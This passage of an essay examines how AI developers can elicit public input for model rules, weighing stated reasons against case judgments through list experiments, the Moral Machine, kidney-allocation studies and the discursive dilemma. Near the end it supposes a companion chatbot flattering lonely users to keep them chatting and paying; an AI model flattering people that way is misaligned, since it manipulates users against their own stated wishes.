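If the draft were Rule A, which forbids political jokes that readers could mistake for fact, participants would see that it allows a labeled joke about their own senator and forbids an unlabeled one about the other party's senator. They should judge each joke before they learn how the rule treats it, so that the rule doesn't influence their judgment. A participant who dislikes the results might drop the rule, or decide that it is fair and accept them. This wouldn't reveal why she rejected the original joke, but it would show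 whether she supports the rule when she can see what it does.

Hard cases can also expose a missing condition. A case about a Muslim user would have shown the problem with the "Religious Adherence" card, which the participant had approved only for Christians. But she had already objected, and the chatbot left the card unchanged, so organizers must also be willing to act on what people tell them.

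People may still approve a rule too readily, as many did with altered answers in the choice blindness experiments. One safeguard is to show each participant several draft rules, only one of which came from her own comments. If she approves all of them equally, her approval is weak evidence that the rule based on her comments reflects her view. Whoever selects the hard cases can also steer the result, so participants and critics should be able to add their own. Some participants also drop out before a second round, perhaps those who cared least or were most annoyed by the first.

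### When people hide their reasons

Some participants know their real reason but would rather not give it. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that people misreport in this way only when four conditions hold: they have a person or organization in mind, think it could learn their answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect a bad consequence if they give a different one. That person or organization can be an interviewer, a spouse, the government, or even the participant herself.

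Anonymous answers address the second condition by making it harder to connect an answer with a person. This should help a participant who is embarrassed about her party loyalty. It is less likely to help one who hides her loyalty because she wants her rule adopted, since her anonymous comment will still count and "could misinform" will still persuade a developer more than "he's on my side".

A list experiment hides individual answers more thoroughly. Half the participants might see four ordinary influences on their judgment of a joke, such as its length and whether it was funny. The other half see the same four plus "the senator belongs to my party". Everyone reports only how many of the influences applied, not which ones. If the averages are 1.8 for the short list and 2.1 for the long one, the difference suggests that party loyalty influenced 30% of people:

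> share influenced = average count for the long list − average count for the short list

*Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) reports that researchers have used list experiments to study subjects such as racial prejudice, corruption and support for militant groups, and that many rely on this simple subtraction.

Lists protect privacy but make the estimate much less precise. With 500 people per list and a typical spread of one item in their counts, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would reduce it to about three points, and matching that precision with lists would take roughly 19,000 people. But answers to a direct question can be badly biased if people lie, so the choice depends on how many are likely to do so.

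Few people usually misreport their views when asked directly, judging by Blair and colleagues' comparison of 30 years of list experiments with direct questions. The typical bias was under 10 percentage points, and they found almost none in measures of prejudice. At ordinary sample sizes, direct questions were often more accurate overall than list experiments, despite the bias. There are exceptions. In other research, 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. A developer's survey about jokes is probably less threatening than questions about drug use, so a plain anonymous question seems a sensible place to start.

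List experiments can't identify whose comment was false, and they probably can't detect motives that people don't recognize in themselves. Someone who believes that party made no difference will leave it out of her count. Changing the senator's party would test for party loyalty whether people were hiding it or unaware of it. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists, describes a version of this method that varies several features at once. In its example, people who would not openly say that they prefer male immigrants can reveal the preference by choosing male profiles. In a survey about AI, the organizers could vary the senator's party, the label, the topic and the harshness of the joke together, so that no single feature stands out as the one they are testing.

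## Which should count when reasons and judgments conflict

These tests may leave an organizer fairly sure that a participant's stated reason did not produce her judgment. In that case, the participant who rejects only jokes about her own party has given a respectable reason but partisan judgments, and the developer must still decide which to base a rule on. More evidence about what moved her won't settle that choice, because it depends on what public input is for.

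### The case for stated reasons

A rule in a constitution affects everyone who uses the model, including people who voted against it or never heard of the survey. Political philosophers in the public reason tradition, which John Rawls did most to shape, hold that people who impose rules on others owe them a justification. Moen's *Collectivizing Public Reason* describes two views of this justification, the stricter of which requires reasons acceptable to all reasonable people. "Could misinform" plausibly meets that standard, but "he's on my side" does not, because it can't justify the rule to a supporter of the other party, even if it caused her verdict. Elster argued that having to give such reasons may also push people toward fairer proposals.

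A developer who follows a participant's stated reason over her judgments would be citing her in support of a rule she might hate in practice. A defender of stated reasons can reply that her reason is an argument rather than a vote. If political jokes mislead people, they do so regardless of why she raised the point, and one participant who raises it helps the developer about as much as a thousand would. But then the developer should judge each reason on its merits and stop counting how many people gave it.

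A made-up reason can even be a good one. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to act sensibly without having reasons. If they then adopt the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, they can use them in later reasoning. He calls this a "useful fiction". In Fiji, for example, taboos keep pregnant women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who obeys only because everyone else does might tell herself that the fish is dangerous. This is true even though it isn't why she avoided the fish, and she can infer from it that she shouldn't feed the fish to a sick relative either.

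Cushman compares this process to a statistical inference from an action to the reasons behind it. In words:

> plausibility of a reason after the action ∝ how strongly the reason would lead to the action × plausibility of the reason beforehand

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to.") This also suggests how the process can go wrong. Loyalty to the senator and worry about misinformation would both lead the participant to reject the joke, so her rejection favors neither explanation. She will settle on whichever explanation she already found more plausible, which for most people is the flattering one.

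The argument also depends on whether the original reaction contains anything worth learning. Cushman measures improvement by biological fitness and leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind they want. In a commentary published with the article, Jesse Graham points out that whole groups rationalize too, citing manifest destiny, an ideology that helped white Americans justify slavery and genocide. Chatbots are also so new that people have had little time to develop useful habits and norms about them. A participant might recoil when a chatbot tells a lonely user that it loves him, and then write that the user could become dependent on it. She may well be right, but her comment is a hypothesis for the developer to check.

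Two other commentators, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, think that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. On their account, giving a reason commits the speaker to acting on it later, because others will think less of her if she doesn't. This strengthens the case for counting stated reasons in a citizens' assembly, where other members can hold speakers to what they said, but hardly at all in an anonymous survey.

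### The case for judgments

People can often judge a case well without being able to say why. In the experiment with Evan and the boxcar, most explanations did not account for the distinction people drew between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A developer who counted only reasons would lose that distinction and give more influence to people who are good at writing comments. Judgments about cases are also closer to what users will experience, because users will see particular answers and may never read the constitution.

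One objection to relying on judgments is that they include prejudices. Rule B, which protects one party from jokes, fits every verdict the participant gave. A defender can reply that judgments are evidence of what people care about, and that a developer doesn't have to obey all of them. That seems right, but the developer then needs a principle for deciding which judgments to set aside, and the judgments may not provide one.

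### Reconciling the two first

Rawls called the third approach reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgments about cases with the principles she accepts, revises whichever she is less willing to keep, and continues until they fit together. The participant might decide to put up with jokes about her own senator, or she might realize that she dislikes jokes about anyone's voting record and start objecting to those about the other party too. Either result has a better claim to be her view than her original comment or verdicts, because she has seen the conflict and decided what to do about it.

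Reconciling reasons with judgments takes time, and people can do it badly. A participant might only find a better excuse for her old verdicts, and the outcome may depend on which cases she sees first. Meanwhile, the model still has to respond to users who ask for jokes. Supporters can answer that organizers need to ask for this effort only when a conflict would change a rule, and can record the other conflicts as unresolved. But someone, probably the developer, still has to decide what the model does in the unresolved cases.

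### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on a particular outcome, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. A priest and an atheist might both want a chatbot to refuse to hear confession, the priest because a machine cannot forgive sins and the atheist because the chatbot would be deceiving the user. Such agreement is enough to justify a rule under the convergence view, the more permissive of the two views Moen describes. Each person needs a sufficient reason of her own, which others must be able to understand but don't have to share.

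Leaving people's reasons out of a rule based on public input is attractive because it keeps their rationalizations out too. Rationalizations can still affect how people vote on the rule, but the developer doesn't have to work out who was rationalizing.

The rule is harder to apply to a new case. If an actor asks the chatbot to play a priest so that he can rehearse a confession scene, the atheist has no objection because nobody is being deceived, but the priest might object. The rule doesn't settle the matter, so the model has to supply a reason of its own. Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest that models behave better in unfamiliar situations when their training includes good reasons. The best reply is to keep these rules narrow, publish the different reasons alongside them, and ask people again when those reasons support different answers. That could work for confessions, but it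 is much harder for a broad principle such as "be honest".

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a famous survey of how machines should behave, shows how much depends on which judgments an organizer collects. People around the world made almost 40 million choices in an online game. In each round, a self-driving car with failed brakes was about to kill one of two groups, and the player chose which. The researchers estimated how much each of nine features affected these choices, much as in policy capturing. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also favored people of higher social status, such as executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

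Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not think policymakers had to follow public opinion about age, but warned that they would have to justify their rules when a car sacrificed a child.

Players had no way to say that a feature should be ignored. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked about 2,350 Americans and Britons how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose which group the car should save, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

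The questions were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have had similar views. If so, at least 86% of people would give both answers (87.7 + 97.9 − 100). These people lean toward saving women but don't want a car to act on that preference, so the forced choice was very misleading about the policy they wanted, even though it was accurate about which way they lean.

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third was to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray had described equal treatment more neutrally, as the car deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This wording lowered support for equal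 treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored all personal features to one that took them into account.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. For social status, the most common setting was equal treatment, which contradicted the players' own choices in the game. For age, players still favored the young. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices, and players may have wanted to look consistent. The status result is therefore more convincing, since players had to move away from their starting points, and the age result is less so. However, the same pattern appeared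 when the researchers looked only at sliders that players had moved.

Status is a fairly easy case. People reject distinguishing between people by status when they have that option, and the distinction would be hard to justify to anyone it harmed. A developer would build it into a car only if they relied solely on the forced choices.

The conflict over age is harder to resolve. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly, but the players who used sliders did not. A reasonable argument for saving the young is that they have more years to lose, so it would be premature to call the preference a bias. Nobody showed people their conflicting answers and asked which they would keep, as reflective equilibrium would require. Until somebody does, a developer who claims public support for either policy is relying on how one survey asked the question.

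### Repeated choices about kidneys

In studies of kidney allocation, people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who has worked on several of these studies, and his colleagues have proposed correcting people's judgments to remove the influence of features that those people say should not matter. Judgments would still determine how much most features count, but people could exclude a feature altogether.

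Suppose the formula that best fits one person's choices adds 2 points for each year of life a patient would gain and 3 for each dependent child, and subtracts 6 for each step on an obesity scale. The person says that obesity should not matter.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 15 (+30) | 10 (+20) |
| Dependent children | 1 (+3) | 2 (+6) |
| Obesity level | 3 (−18) | 1 (−6) |
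| Total | 15 | 20 |
| Total without obesity | 33 | 26 |

Her uncorrected formula gives the kidney to Patient 2, and the corrected one gives it to Patient 1. Researchers should estimate all the weights together and then set the obesity weight to zero. If they leave obesity out from the start, the weights on correlated features, such as a higher risk of rejection, can absorb some of its influence.

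A strength of this proposal is that people can say what ought to matter without knowing what caused their choices. But they may give the respectable answer without thinking it through. This participant might have marked down obese patients because she expected them to have more complications. If so, she had a medical reason that deserves discussion, and she might withdraw her veto once she saw its effect.

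The correction works well for kidney allocation because each choice compares two patients. It works less well for the participant who objects to jokes about her own party. If she says that party should not matter, the developer knows to treat the two jokes alike but can't tell from her verdicts whether the AI should write both or refuse both.

People also change their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analyzed the choices of 404 people who each completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient was better in some ways and worse in others. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study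 with up to ten sessions, found that people changed their answers to controversial cases 10% to 18% of the time. In its second experiment, people changed their answers to uncontroversial cases at most about 1% of the time.

People who compared the same chatbot answers again after three days were about as inconsistent as someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time. So in hard cases, a choice that conflicts with a person's stated reason may just be one she would have made differently on another day.

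Some of the changes were systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each person's choices in each session, and found that many of the more consistent people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. These people may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a developer should follow their later choices. Or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the earlier choices are better. Because the choices alone don't show which explanation is right, the researchers call for data on people's reasoning as well. That is a good argument for collecting reasons even if developers ultimately follow the judgments. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) took a step toward this by interviewing 20 people about their reasons for such choices.

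Kidney studies can also hide indecision, just as the Moral Machine hid a preference for equality. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers from earlier studies with those of language models, most of which are now outdated. When they had an option such as flipping a coin, people were much more likely than the models to express indecision. When they had to pick a patient, about 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 6% or less for every model. A model that always gives the majority's answer may match most people's judgments without showing how divided or unsure they were.

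### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A group's reasons can conflict with its judgments even if no member's do. Suppose A, B and C are deciding whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Each thinks it should refuse only if both the request is dangerous and chatbots should refuse dangerous requests.

| | Is the request dangerous? | Should chatbots refuse dangerous requests? | Should it refuse this one? |
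|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, and majorities accept both premises, yet only A would refuse. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. As Moen explains, Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting procedure, majority or otherwise, can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give everyone equal weight, settle each question in the same way using only the votes on that question, and still guarantee a consistent result.

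The chatbot refuses if the group votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, but helps if the group votes on the conclusion directly. In the second case, the group has no shared reason for its decision. Collective Constitutional AI resembles the vote on premises, since people vote on general principles and the model applies them to each request.

Voting on premises has a real advantage when people reach their premises honestly. Suppose both premises are true, and each of the three people has an independent 70% chance of being right about each one. A majority will be right about a given premise 78% of the time, and about both 61% of the time. If they vote only on the conclusion, they will correctly refuse about 49% of the time, because each person needs to be right about both premises. (If either premise is false, voting on the conclusion is somewhat more reliable.)

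The advantage disappears if people choose their conclusions first and make up premises to fit. Someone who wants the chatbot to help needs to reject only one premise, either that the request is dangerous or that the chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, and can accept the other because it sounds responsible. Suppose only 10 of 100 people want a refusal. If the other 90 split evenly over which premise to reject, each premise passes by 55 votes to 45, and the chatbot refuses even though 90 people wanted it to help. If 60 of the 90 deny that the request is dangerous and 30 reject the rule, the first premise fails and the chatbot helps. The same 90 people want it to help in both cases, so the outcome depends on which excuse they found first or which one a campaign suggested.

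Moen defends asking groups to find shared reasons through discussion, partly because it encourages members to say what they know. That seems worthwhile as long as the reasons influence people's conclusions. Organizers can check whether they do before counting votes on premises. If B really thinks chatbots should answer dangerous requests, she should also accept answers to other requests she considers dangerous. If she doesn't, her vote on the conclusion is better evidence of what she wants than her vote on the rule.

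### Who may overrule a participant

A developer may benefit from calling a participant's reason a rationalization. Suppose participants write that a companion chatbot should stop flattering them, but rate its flattering replies higher. A company that earns more when people chat longer has an incentive to conclude that the ratings show what participants really want. But participants may enjoy flattery and still wish the chatbot would stop, as someone can enjoy cigarettes and want to quit. Flattery would then be an operative value they don't endorse, and their written request would be the better guide to what they think the chatbot should do.

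The strongest objection to overruling people is that it is paternalistic. A developer who replaces a participant's answer with what she supposedly values is diagnosing her, although the survey asked for her opinion. Taking her at her word could leave her with a rule she would hate, but that justifies showing her the evidence and letting her respond, not changing her answer without telling her. The researchers who worked with 412 Food Rescue showed people this kind of evidence by letting them compare their own rules with models of their choices.

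How much authority the commenter has depends on the question. An experiment can show what caused her verdict more reliably than her own account, but most such experiments reveal causes only for groups and can't justify dismissing one person's comment. She has the final say on which principles she endorses, since nobody can endorse one for her. But she can't decide alone what the AI does, because the rule will affect other people. A developer can therefore refuse to protect her party from jokes because it would be unfair to everyone else, without claiming to know her mind better than she does.

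Testing one side's reasons more than the other's can distort the result even if every test is accurate. Suppose 100 people give reasons for a stricter rule and 100 give reasons for a looser one, and 30 on each side are rationalizing. A developer who prefers the looser rule tests only the reasons for the stricter one, correctly identifies the 30 rationalizations, and discards those people's votes. Support for the looser rule rises from 50% to 59%.

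Experts are not obviously safer judges. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) argue that rationalization may play a large role in the professional work of philosophers and moral psychologists, and that it typically makes people overconfident. Developers have at least as much at stake in their own conclusions. They should choose the tests before they read the comments, apply them equally to reasons they like, and let outsiders see which comments they discounted and why. If a participant objects that a chatbot flatters lonely people to keep them paying, the company still has to answer the argument, even if her own ratings suggest she enjoyed the flattery.
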